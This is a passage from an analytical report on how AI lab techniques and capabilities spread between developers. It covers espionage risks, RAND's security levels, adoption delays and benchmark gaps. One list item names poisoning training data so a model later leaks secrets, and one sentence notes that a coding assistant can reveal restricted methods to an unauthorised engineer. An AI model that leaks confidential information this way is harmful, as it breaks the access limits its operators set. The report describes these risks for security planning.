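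Lawsuits and prosecutions give a skewed picture of what moves between labs. Computers log downloads and uploads, so companies can detect copied files and show a judge exactly what an employee took. An engineer who leaves with only what they remember gives the company nothing to sue over. The small number of court cases about training methods is therefore weak evidence that such methods stay within the lab that developed them.

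### Casual conversation

Employees can pass on a technique without changing jobs. For their RAND study, published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts on how outsiders might obtain a lab's algorithmic insights. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed remotely. The researchers also held eight interviews.

They identified 44 attack vectors, or ways of getting the information. Thirty-eight came from an earlier RAND study on protecting model weights. The other six matter more for ideas than for enormous files:

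- recruiting or questioning former employees
- drawing secrets out of current employees in apparently innocent conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks information

The experts were most worried about people. They saw employees giving away secrets in casual conversation, at conferences or at social events as a major risk that technical controls can't remove. They also judged that even the weakest attacker in the study, roughly one person with a few days and $1,000, could feasibly get secrets from former employees, who may not realise that something they know is a secret.

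This finding was a judgement about what could happen, not a count of leaks. Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI research, compared with three in human intelligence operations, and people who specialise in recruiting spies may be inclined to see opportunities for it. But some first-hand evidence supports the finding. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and drafted the post by Buck and Anders, writes that researchers at frontier companies occasionally volunteer what look like leaks of important proprietary information to him. He wasn't trying to steal anything, and a competitor with friends at the same companies could presumably hear as much.

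### The cost of compartments

The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing research so each person knows only what their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security, each designed to stop a stronger attacker than the last.

| Level | Intended to stop | Examples of measures | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of important computers | Very small |
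| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it | Small |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments with code names, no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
| 4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | Encryption between compartments, restrictions on travel and remote work | Changes how the company operates |
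| 5 | Most of those agencies' top-priority operations | No one in more than one top compartment, no remote work, housing on site | Severe |

A lab can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, but it has to share ideas more widely because people need them to do their jobs. A researcher designing a new architecture may need to know what the data team has learned and which tricks keep a large run stable. Teams that can't share what they learn may repeat one another's failures, and a lab that restricts sharing too much could slow its own research more than it slows its rivals.

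An AI coding assistant with access to all of a company's code can also suggest part of a secret method to an engineer who isn't allowed to see it. The experts broadly agreed that stronger security would be valuable but expensive, and they disagreed about whether it was worth the cost.

OpenAI reportedly kept o1's details from most of its own staff. This secrecy may have helped keep rivals from catching up before the launch, but after that it delayed them by only weeks or months.

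### Spies, tents and turnstiles

By late 2026 some labs were adopting measures from the upper half of RAND's scale. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited people from American intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the *Financial Times* investigation that reported these details.

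The companies worry mainly about foreign governments, a danger that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned about in 2024. Anthropic told investors in a regulatory filing that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that governments or competitors might pressure staff after they joined.

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology (Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). This method is on RAND's list.

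Internal barriers and background checks may stop spies and limit what each employee learns, but they don't stop a researcher from lawfully resigning and joining another American lab. Such moves are a more common way for know-how to spread between these labs than spying.

### What insider knowledge is worth

Shlegeris guesses that he would value a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with all the private information that usually comes with it, as much as a crystal ball showing him everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months later. AI company staff he asked gave a similar median answer, but he didn't carry out a formal survey and says he isn't very sure of the figure.

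The number is low partly because Shlegeris talks to people at these companies all the time and hears many of the rumours, so he would learn less from a job there than most people would. Employees also see mainly their own company's secrets, and not all of those. Shlegeris thinks taking a technical job at a company would close more than half of the information gap between someone like him and its chief executive.

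More importantly, he was estimating how much the information would help make AI safe. He thinks the most valuable inside knowledge for that purpose is how companies train models to behave well and deal with problems, followed by early knowledge of what new models can do, and then by algorithms and architecture. He doubts that any publicly known change in architecture since OpenAI's first GPT model matters for understanding alignment. A competitor would value the same secrets very differently. DeepSeek's compressed cache may be irrelevant to whether a model has dangerous goals, but could save a competitor a lot of memory.

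The 2.5-month figure is therefore not a measured delay between labs, although it happens to be close to the 2.3 months DeepSeek took to follow o1-preview. A lab that hires a competitor's engineer might gain much more than 2.5 months if the engineer knows how to fix a training run that keeps failing, or nothing if its own researchers have already found the fix.

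## The delays compared, and what made them short or long

Rivals adopted most of the techniques in the earlier sections within a year of the first public sign, but mixture-of-experts took more than six years. Publishing a method in full didn't reliably make it spread faster. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it trained o1, yet five of the eight listed labs had reasoning models 4.3 months later. DeepSeek published the equations and weights for latent attention, but 31 months later only two of the eight, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are known to use it.

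The table lists 11 techniques, with the fastest to reach a rival first. All delays are in months.

| Technique and first public sign | Kept secret | First rival | Wide adoption | Main route | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention (Google, May 2023) | Unknown | 2 | 13 | Paper, probably parallel work | Dates firm, but Meta chose the design before Google's paper |
| Many small experts (DeepSeek, January 2024) | Unknown | 2 | 19, if Llama 4 counts | Paper and open weights | Firm for the first rival, arguable for the fifth lab |
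| Reasoning training (OpenAI, September 2024) | At least 10 | 2.3 | 4.3 | Demonstration | Release dates firm, early rivals' methods inferred |
| Agent training on browsing tasks (OpenAI, February 2025) | Unknown | 4.5 | Unknown | Demonstration | Weak, since a closed lab may have been earlier |
| Sparse attention with an indexer (DeepSeek, September 2025) | Unknown | 5 (Z.ai), 14 for a listed lab | Not reached, 2 or 3 labs | Paper, code and open weights | Firm for open models only |
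| Balancing without an auxiliary loss (DeepSeek, August 2024) | Unknown | 6 | Not reached, 2 labs | Paper and open weights | Firm for open models only |
| Latent attention (DeepSeek, May 2024) | Unknown | 9 | Not reached, 2 labs | Paper and open weights | Firm for open models only |
| Gated DeltaNet (academics and Nvidia, December 2024) | Unknown | 9 | Not reached, 2 labs | Paper and a shared author | Firm for open models only |
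| Chinchilla scaling (DeepMind, March 2022) | Unknown | 11 | Unknown | Paper | Upper limit, since two labs may already have known |
| Training at GPT-3's scale (OpenAI, May 2020) | About 7 | 12 (Naver) | Unknown | Paper and shared software | Secret period estimated, unpublished rivals possible |
| Mixture-of-experts (Google, January 2017) | Unknown | 74 | 86 | Paper | Relies on leaks about GPT-4; 82 and 97 on confirmed uses |

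The median delay before the first rival lab adopts a technique is six months. Only four of the techniques have reached five listed labs, and whether one of those four counts depends on how strictly you define a small expert.

The column for time kept secret has only two figures, both rough and both for OpenAI. The figure for reasoning could drop to a few weeks if the press report about Q* counted as the first public sign. For the other innovations, nobody outside the lab that invented them knows how long it had a working version before publishing.

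GPT-4's training methods and FlashAttention have no rows, because outsiders can't tell which other labs use them.

### Six properties of an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe six properties of an algorithmic insight but don't rate individual techniques on them. The histories of the techniques compared here suggest how each property applies.

- *Complexity* is how much there is to explain or copy. The Chinchilla result fits in a sentence, and grouped-query attention only changes how many sets of keys and values a layer stores. A mixture-of-experts model needs a router, a way to balance the experts, and software that moves tokens between chips.
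- *Access* is how many people inside the lab need the insight to do their jobs. OpenAI could hide o1's details from most of its staff while it was a research project. Latent attention is harder to confine, because the engineers who run the model for customers have to write code for it.
- *Medium* is where the insight is recorded. Open-weight files contain the exact layout of small experts, latent attention and the indexer. They don't contain the rewards used in reasoning training or the amount of text a model learned from.
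- *Observability* is whether outsiders can detect the insight from the system's behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of something easy to notice and reverse-engineer. At the other extreme is a subtle training trick that leaves no signature.
- *Transferability* is how well the insight works in other models, on other chips or for other tasks. Meta used grouped-query attention in Llama 3 models of every size, while latent attention reportedly works well only in large models. FlashAttention's original code ran on Nvidia GPUs, so Google would have needed its own version.
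- *Shelf life* is how long the insight stays valuable before someone improves on it or discovers it independently. DeepSeek replaced its indexer design in its flagship after about seven months. Labs still use mixture-of-experts nearly ten years after Google's paper.

Observability best explains how quickly reasoning models spread. Anyone who used o1 could see that it thought at length before answering and that this helped with maths. GPT-4's customers couldn't see that it was a mixture-of-experts model, and the first outside accounts of its design were leaks.

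Access and medium matter much less once a lab has published a method, because rivals can read about it. Seven of the 11 techniques became public mainly through papers from Google or DeepSeek. The delays for these depend more on how much work a rival has to do to use the idea and whether it expects the work to be worthwhile. The six properties only partly cover these two factors, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues designed them to help labs protect secrets.

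### Does new engineering slow a technique down?

One might expect simple, visible techniques to spread in months, and those that need new engineering to take years even when published. Economists have found something similar in other industries. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, reports that innovations spread more slowly when users need new kinds of knowledge or several organisations have to coordinate.

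The evidence that simple techniques spread quickly is fairly good. Grouped-query attention and small experts each appeared in a rival's model after two months. Chinchilla spread more slowly, although it is the simplest idea in the table. A lab that learns of a better ratio of text to parameters can't apply it to a model it has already trained, so it has to wait for its next training run.

The evidence that engineering causes delays of years is weaker, because only mixture-of-experts took that long to reach a rival. It needed a lot of engineering, but it is also the oldest technique in the table, and four of the eight listed labs didn't exist when Google published it, so the effects of difficulty and age are hard to separate. Counting from *GShard*, which showed in 2020 that the design worked in transformers, cuts the time to first rival from 74 months to 33, still much longer than any other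 delay in the table.

New engineering work delays adoption mainly when each lab has to repeat it. FlashAttention was hard to write, but it was part of PyTorch within ten months because its inventors gave away the code.

Engineering difficulty also doesn't fully explain why labs turned techniques down. Google made PaLM dense although it could have built a mixture-of-experts model. Meta and Alibaba could presumably build models with latent attention, as Sarvam has, but they had less to gain from switching because they already had grouped-query attention.

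Mansfield gives a better explanation than engineering alone, listing an innovation's profitability and the investment it requires among the main influences on how fast it spreads. Better software made mixture-of-experts cheaper to try, and the rising cost of dense models made its savings more valuable. Reasoning training was favorable on both profitability and investment from the start, because OpenAI's charts showed the benefit and a rival could begin with a base model it already had.

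### AlphaFold 2: a near match from a short description

The speed with which academics followed AlphaFold 2 shows how much a demonstration can help a capable rival. DeepMind presented the system in December 2020 at CASP14, that year's round of a biennial contest in which research groups predict the shapes of proteins. It was far more accurate than any other entry, but DeepMind gave only an outline of how it worked.

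Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five things they knew from the conference:

1. AlphaFold 2 started from lists of related protein sequences, not from statistics calculated from them.
2. It used attention to relate parts of a protein that are far apart in the sequence.
3. It had two tracks, one for the sequence and one for a map of distances within the protein, and passed information between them.
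4. It then adjusted the positions of the atoms directly in three dimensions.
5. DeepMind trained all of this together, so that errors in the final shape corrected every earlier step.

Baek's team, led by David Baker at the University of Washington, didn't know DeepMind's exact architecture, the measure of error used in training or the other training methods. They tried many ways of combining the five features, and a two-track version clearly beat their previous system. They then added a third track and called the result RoseTTAFold. The third track let the network work on the three-dimensional shape at the same time as the sequence and distances, whereas AlphaFold 2 worked on the shape only after processing the other two.

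An automated public test was evaluating RoseTTAFold by 15 May 2021, less than six months after the conference. Both teams published their papers on 15 July. Epoch AI read the average TM-scores on the CASP14 proteins off a chart in Baek's paper. The TM-score rates how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, with 100% for a perfect match.

| | AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold |
|---|---|---|
| Average TM-score | 90.2% | 80.3% |
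| Estimated training compute (operations) | 3 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |

UW Medicine's press release *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* says the team had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance, which is generous given the ten-point gap. Baek and colleagues suggest that their limited hardware might explain the gap, but so might their lack of details that DeepMind hadn't yet disclosed.

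DeepMind's result still changed what the team worked on. "Our work is really based on their advances," Baker told *Science*, as quoted by GeekWire. Before the conference, researchers could reasonably doubt that a neural network would ever be this accurate. Once they knew it was possible and had a short list of features to try, they could spend months on failed combinations with some confidence that one would work.

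The case is weaker evidence about what happens when a lab reveals only a result. Baker's team had those five features to work from, which is probably more than OpenAI's rivals learned from the o1 announcement. The team had also come second at CASP14, so it was unusually well placed to use them. A group with no experience of protein prediction could have heard the same talk and made no progress.

### How older industries compare

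Mansfield's 1985 study, *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, is the usual comparison. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021), in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, describe its sample as 100 randomly chosen American firms that did a lot of research, from 13 manufacturing industries. The study found that development decisions leaked out in 12 to 18 months and technical details in about a year.

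Those delays end when rivals have the information, not when they release something. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen's measure is closer to the time to first rival. It comes from a 2014 survey of small and medium-sized firms in Flanders, in northern Belgium, that repeated Mansfield's questions and also asked about imitation.

| Flemish survey | Average delay | Firms that gave a time |
|---|---|---|
| Until rivals learned of important research decisions | 14.9 months | 82 |
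| From a product's launch until a rival imitated it | 19.0 months | 97 |

The averages are approximate because firms found the questions about timing hard to answer. Still, the leak figure is close to Mansfield's from three decades earlier, before the internet arrived. Ten of the 11 AI techniques reached a rival within 12 months, so they spread faster than the typical Flemish product.

Another of Mansfield's studies compared how long imitators and inventors took. Across 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries, imitation took on average about 70% as long as the original development. For about half the products, the ratio was either below 40% or above 100%. If OpenAI worked on reasoning for at least ten months and DeepSeek started only when it saw o1-preview, R1 took at most 43% as long. But DeepSeek had already published R1's training algorithm by then,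 so it probably started earlier.

Mixture-of-experts seems to have spread much more like an ordinary industrial technique. Mansfield found that important new methods generally took more than ten years to reach all the major American firms in coal, steel, railways and brewing. If the leaks about GPT-4 are right, mixture-of-experts took just over eight years to reach seven of the eight listed labs. It is unclear whether Anthropic, the eighth, uses it.

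### Techniques that never leaked

The table can include only techniques that outsiders know about. If a lab found a valuable method in 2023 and has kept it secret, the method has no row, and its long delay doesn't count towards any average. The listed delays are therefore biased towards fast spread.

An invented example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose labs develop 20 techniques in the same month. Ten reach a rival after 4 months, and the other ten stay secret for 36 months. Someone who looks two years later sees only the first ten and calculates an average delay of 4 months, when the true average is 20 months.

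The economists Machlup and Penrose described this problem in 1950. In a passage quoted by Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, they said that firms patent only what they can't hide, while "concealable inventions remain concealed". Training methods should be relatively easy to conceal because customers never see them. Mansfield's *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change* cites a similar argument from the 1960s, that firms can often keep new processes secret and that rivals struggle to find out which processes a firm uses.

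von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, gives an example from American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. One company found a way to roll a particular shape that no other minimill could make. It kept the method to itself for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at a trade meeting. A survey of known techniques carried out before that meeting would have missed it completely.

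The secrets that leak may be the less important ones. Von Hippel also found that staff at 10 of the 11 companies he studied routinely traded technical know-how with other firms, sometimes including direct rivals, but engineers wouldn't share information they thought was vital to their company. If researchers at AI labs behave the same way, gossip spreads useful tricks faster than it spreads the methods that keep a lab ahead.

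The list of inventors also suggests that some techniques are missing. DeepSeek and Google (including DeepMind) invented seven of the 11, OpenAI three, and academics working with Nvidia one. None comes from Anthropic, which competes for the lead and has not disclosed its models' architecture. Anthropic is much more likely to have kept its best methods private than to have none.

Several kinds of evidence could reveal a hidden technique:

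- *Later disclosures.* OpenAI's gpt-oss first confirmed in August 2025 that the company used mixture-of-experts, more than two years after the leaks about GPT-4. A lab that published an old method and said when it first worked would fill a gap in the column for time kept secret.
- *Court filings.* A company that sues over a stolen method has to describe it at least to the judge. The lawsuits between labs have mostly concerned copied files, however, and much of the technical detail in any future case might stay sealed.
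- *Unexplained efficiency.* A lab that gets much better results than its compute would predict may have a method nobody else has. It may also have better data, more compute than outsiders think, or a stronger model to learn from.

None of these would establish how many techniques labs keep secret. Techniques are easiest to hide when they leave no trace in the finished model and the lab has no reason to talk about them.

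### When two labs have the same idea

A short delay can also mean that neither lab copied the other. DeepSeek's *Native Sparse Attention* and Moonshot's MoBA, which both select blocks of text to read, came out within days of each other in February 2025. Neither lab could have designed, trained and tested a model in that time. A simpler explanation is that both labs wanted to process long texts with less computation and had read the same earlier research, though staff might have talked beforehand.

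Grouped-query attention may be another example, since Meta must have chosen it before Google's paper came out. The two-month delay in the table is the actual time between the releases, but it is therefore almost no evidence of how quickly Meta can learn from Google.

The details of a design sometimes show whether a lab borrowed from another or worked independently. Moonshot's Kimi K2 shares so many details with DeepSeek-V3 that coincidence is very unlikely. Differences are less informative. RoseTTAFold's architecture differed from AlphaFold 2's, and without Baker's own account, someone might have concluded that his team had worked independently.

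Independent discovery limits what a lab can gain by keeping a method secret. A rival gets the method either by learning it from the inventor or by finding it alone, whichever happens first. If copying would take four months and independent discovery six, perfect secrecy gains the inventor only two months, but if independent discovery would take three years, it gains 32 months. Labs rarely know which situation they are in. Even looking back on GPT-3 two years later, Cottier could say only that another developer would have reached the same result between 1 and 18 months after it.

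## Whether the gap between developers has widened since 2023

The gap between the leading AI developers is narrower now than it was in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed ahead of every rival for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months. Most of the narrowing had happened by early 2025, and some measures suggest that labs ranked below the top three have fallen slightly further behind since then. Individual techniques don't seem to take longer to spread between labs than they did in 2023, but the data would not include any technique that a lab had kept secret.

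### Looking back and looking forward

In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the benchmark thresholds that OpenAI's o1-preview had passed 4.3 months earlier. This figure is both how long before R1's release the leader had reached that level and how long after o1-preview's release a follower took to match it.

Looking back and looking forward give the same lag for this pair, but different lags for the leader and follower on a given day. By the time R1 came out, OpenAI had released the full version of o1, which was considerably better than o1-preview. The backward view puts DeepSeek 4.3 months behind. In the forward view, the first open-weight model to score as high as o1 on the index described below came 7.2 months after o1, from Alibaba. Nobody could have known the forward figure in January 2025, so most published estimates look back.

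Models also improve in jumps, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI gives o1-preview 136.0, R1 139.9 and o1 142.8. When R1 was released, o1-preview was 4.3 months old and o1 was 34 days old. Either age is a defensible measure of the gap.

The index copes with the fact that few models take every test. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that it fits one capability number for each model and two numbers for each benchmark. Written as a formula, the idea is:

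expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply benchmark scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fitted values are the ones that best predict all the known benchmark scores together. GPT-5 has a capability score of 150, and Epoch AI found that the highest capability score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

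### Open-weight models

Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. Besides its averages across all benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate result for cybersecurity.

| Estimate | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all benchmarks | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, all benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
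| A comparison across 17 benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by an average of four months is the lowest of three reasonable readings of its data. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the latest date on which the closed leader was not significantly better, meaning that the open model won in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. Requiring a strictly higher score would have raised the average lag to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which is nearly seven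 months of progress at 14 points a year.

The choice of tests matters about as much. The 17-benchmark comparison, which also supplied the 4.3-month figure for R1, produced about 110 usable gaps by setting thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or by accident, which probably makes open models look better on public tests than on private ones. But people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies for open models to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured server could make those models look worse than they are.

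The gap for a single model also varies by skill. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but level with Opus 4.5, which was seven months older, on longer simulated attacks.

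The estimated gap for Moonshot's Kimi K3 depends heavily on the choice of index. scaling01 puts it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American leaders on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary Epoch score. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the first index, and Kimi K3 is especially good at these. Epoch's tests at that time included hard mathematics, where Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

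Raschka's figures come from another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time. The gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 64 days at its release in November to 93 days by 3 December, although neither it nor the older Claude model it matched had changed. A gap measured on a fixed date grows by a day every day until the trailing developer releases something better, so it isn't comparable with a gap measured at release.

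### Has the open-weight gap grown?

In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has since grown on both public and private tests. Epoch AI's estimate also rose, from three months to four, but the first figure is an average over nearly three years and the second over only five months. The one-month difference could easily reflect the timing of a few releases.

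*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the time open models take to match closed ones halves with each era. It divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. In the first era, open models didn't match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview in the second era and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 in the third, which covers models that work as agents.

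Three eras are little evidence of a trend, and the last change depends on which model is used as the starting point. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the chosen benchmarks, and open models took six months to match it. The delay in the second era also depends on the choice of benchmarks. It is 8.5 months rather than 4.3 because the original R1 fell short of o1-preview on these benchmarks, and only an updated version in May 2025 caught up.

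Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle that could explain both findings. A closed lab makes a large advance and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. The gap would be small late in one cycle, as it was in January 2025, and larger early in the next, even if each cycle were shorter than the last. AISI's cybersecurity results also suggest that open models are catching up. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for earlier open models.

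### The gap among the leading labs

Open-weight models are only an indirect measure of competition among the top developers, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell closed models. Epoch AI's scores for those closed models show how long each of several OpenAI releases kept its advantage. The last column includes OpenAI in its count of five labs, drawn from the same eight as the figures for wide adoption.

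| OpenAI model | Until another developer matched its score | Until five listed labs had matched it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About 12 months (Anthropic) | 16–18 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 4.3 months (DeepSeek) | 5.4–6.9 months |
| o1, December 2024 | 3.2 months (Google) | 7.2 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.4 months (Google) | 8.4 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 2.8 months (Anthropic) | Not by June 2026 |

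The figure for GPT-4 is a range because some models from 2024 have no score. The range for o1-preview reflects two possible dates for xAI's Grok 3, its launch in February 2025 and April, when developers could first use it in their own software.

The gap fell too much after GPT-4 for scoring to explain the change. Since then, the closest rival has taken about three or four months to catch up each time, with no sign of the gap widening. The wider group of developers caught up fastest with o1-preview and has taken a little longer with each flagship since. That agrees with the 17-benchmark comparison, which found the smallest gap in early 2025. However, three models are too few to establish a trend, and o1-preview was an unfinished version that OpenAI improved on within about three months.

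Judging by each lab's best model, the labs' relative positions changed more between mid-2025 and mid-2026 than the overall gap did. The delays below are measured from the first model by any developer to score at least as high, which gives the shorter of the two possible figures.

| Lab | Best model by August 2025 | Months behind at release | Best model by June 2026 | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
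| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.4 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 6.7 | Muse Spark | 3.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 6.8 | Kimi K2.6 | 5.0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | 3.3 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 0–1 | Grok 4.3 Beta | At least 8.3 |
| DeepSeek | R1 (May update) | 5.3 | V4-Pro | At least 8.5 |

OpenAI had the highest score on both dates. The median lag of the other seven labs rose from 4.4 months to 5.0, which is too small a change to mean much. Google, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot moved closer to the front, while Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek fell further behind. If secrecy were the main cause of these gaps, one might expect all seven to have fallen further behind.

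Small revisions to scores can change which developer leads. In May 2026, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6, enough to lead for two weeks in February and March. By July, Epoch AI had revised the score to 155.1, which put the model half a month behind.

A company can lead for much longer than any one of its models. The Decoder reports that the top-ranked model has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the typical leader lasted about seven weeks. In many of those changes, a company must have been replacing its own model. OpenAI held first place from September 2024 to March 2025, then again from April to November 2025, apart from perhaps a few weeks when Grok 4 was about level. It led again from December 2025 until at least June 2026. Competitors have stayed close behind OpenAI but have seldom led for long.

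According to Epoch AI, Chinese developers have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Their average lag is longer than that of open-weight models, partly because the American company Meta made some of the best open models in 2023 and 2024.

### Models that outsiders can't test

All these figures leave out models that labs haven't released, and one such model could reverse the order of the leading labs. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April but didn't release it to the general public. scaling01 converted Anthropic's own capability measure to Epoch's scale and estimated that Mythos Preview would score 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. On 23 April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro became the first public model to score that high. Anthropic didn't have a comparable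 public model until Fable 5 in June.

Among public models, Anthropic reached this level 1.5 months after OpenAI. If Mythos Preview is included, Anthropic was probably at least two weeks ahead. But OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it, so it is unknown which company reached this level first.

Labs also delayed releasing finished models in 2023. Cloutier and colleagues put the wait between the end of GPT-4's training and its release at 218 days. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as they assume, the public could use a comparable model 114 days later. These two cases suggest that private leads haven't grown, but they are weak evidence because Anthropic may have had a better model than Mythos by June.

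In July 2026, scaling01 extended the Chinese labs' trend on Epoch's index and predicted that they would reach Mythos Preview's score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model. The predicted delay was just under nine months when scaling01 used only the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai, the two fastest-improving Chinese labs.

Moonshot may have beaten that forecast. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model scored above Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and scaling01 considers Fable 5 about as capable as Mythos Preview. That would put the delay at about seven months. This figure is uncertain, though, because Kimi K3 did much better on a similar index than on Epoch's.

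### How much of a lead is "secret sauce"?

A lab can lead because it has better methods or because it uses more compute. Mertens and colleagues tried to separate the two in their study of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, using this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b · log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is a model's MMLU-Pro score after a correction for guessing. The left side stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. Compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The period term stands for shared progress, and the developer term stands for a company's own advantage.

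The estimate for b is 0.789, so ten times more compute adds 0.789 to the left side. The left side is 0.692 higher for models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, than for models from the first period with the same compute. Dividing 0.692 by b and raising 10 to that power converts this gain into compute, which gives 10^(0.692/0.789) = 7.5. A developer in the last period could reach a given score with 7.5 times less compute than one in the first.

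The same conversion gives each developer's efficiency compared with small developers.

| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Equivalent multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3 |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 4.8 |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6.2 |
| Alibaba | 0.667 (0.198) | 7.0 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 8.7 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10.5 |
| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13.4 |

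Developer effects explained 14–18% of the differences in performance in the two main samples, and as much as 34% in narrower ones. But the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are extremely imprecise because few of their models are in the data. A rough 95% range for OpenAI's multiple is 0.2 to about 550. The study is good evidence that some developers are more efficient than others, but it can't rank the closed labs.

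Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After accounting for compute, period and developer, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. Some of this variation comes from models built for special purposes, and some may come from techniques that a company discovered partway through the period, which a fixed developer effect can't capture.

At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. They compare the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. On the stretched scale the score rose by 2.5. Additional compute accounts for +2.9, shared progress for +0.7 and developer effects for +0.3, while GPT-4.5's low efficiency for an OpenAI model subtracts 1.3. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

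That result depends on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. Mertens and colleagues used 4 × 10²⁷ operations, from a website that estimates the size of closed models, whereas Epoch AI's estimate is 3.8 × 10²⁶, about a tenth as much. With Epoch AI's estimate, compute at the frontier would have grown about 480-fold instead of 5,000-fold, and with the same value of b it would account for +2.1 instead of +2.9. That is still most of the rise, so the main conclusion holds. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any of the website's estimates, and compute remained the largest factor.

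The study provides little evidence on whether the gap has widened since 2023. It estimates one effect for each developer over the whole period, and it had too few models to test whether those effects grew. It also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data didn't cover the compute such models use while answering. Adding them made frontier progress appear less dependent on compute, though compute was still the most important factor. OpenAI closely guarded its training method for reasoning, so the omission removes one of the best chances to observe the effect of a secret technique.

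Even a precise developer effect would still mix secret methods with data quality and distillation.

### Techniques and capabilities since 2023

Differences in compute may well explain much of the remaining gap. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

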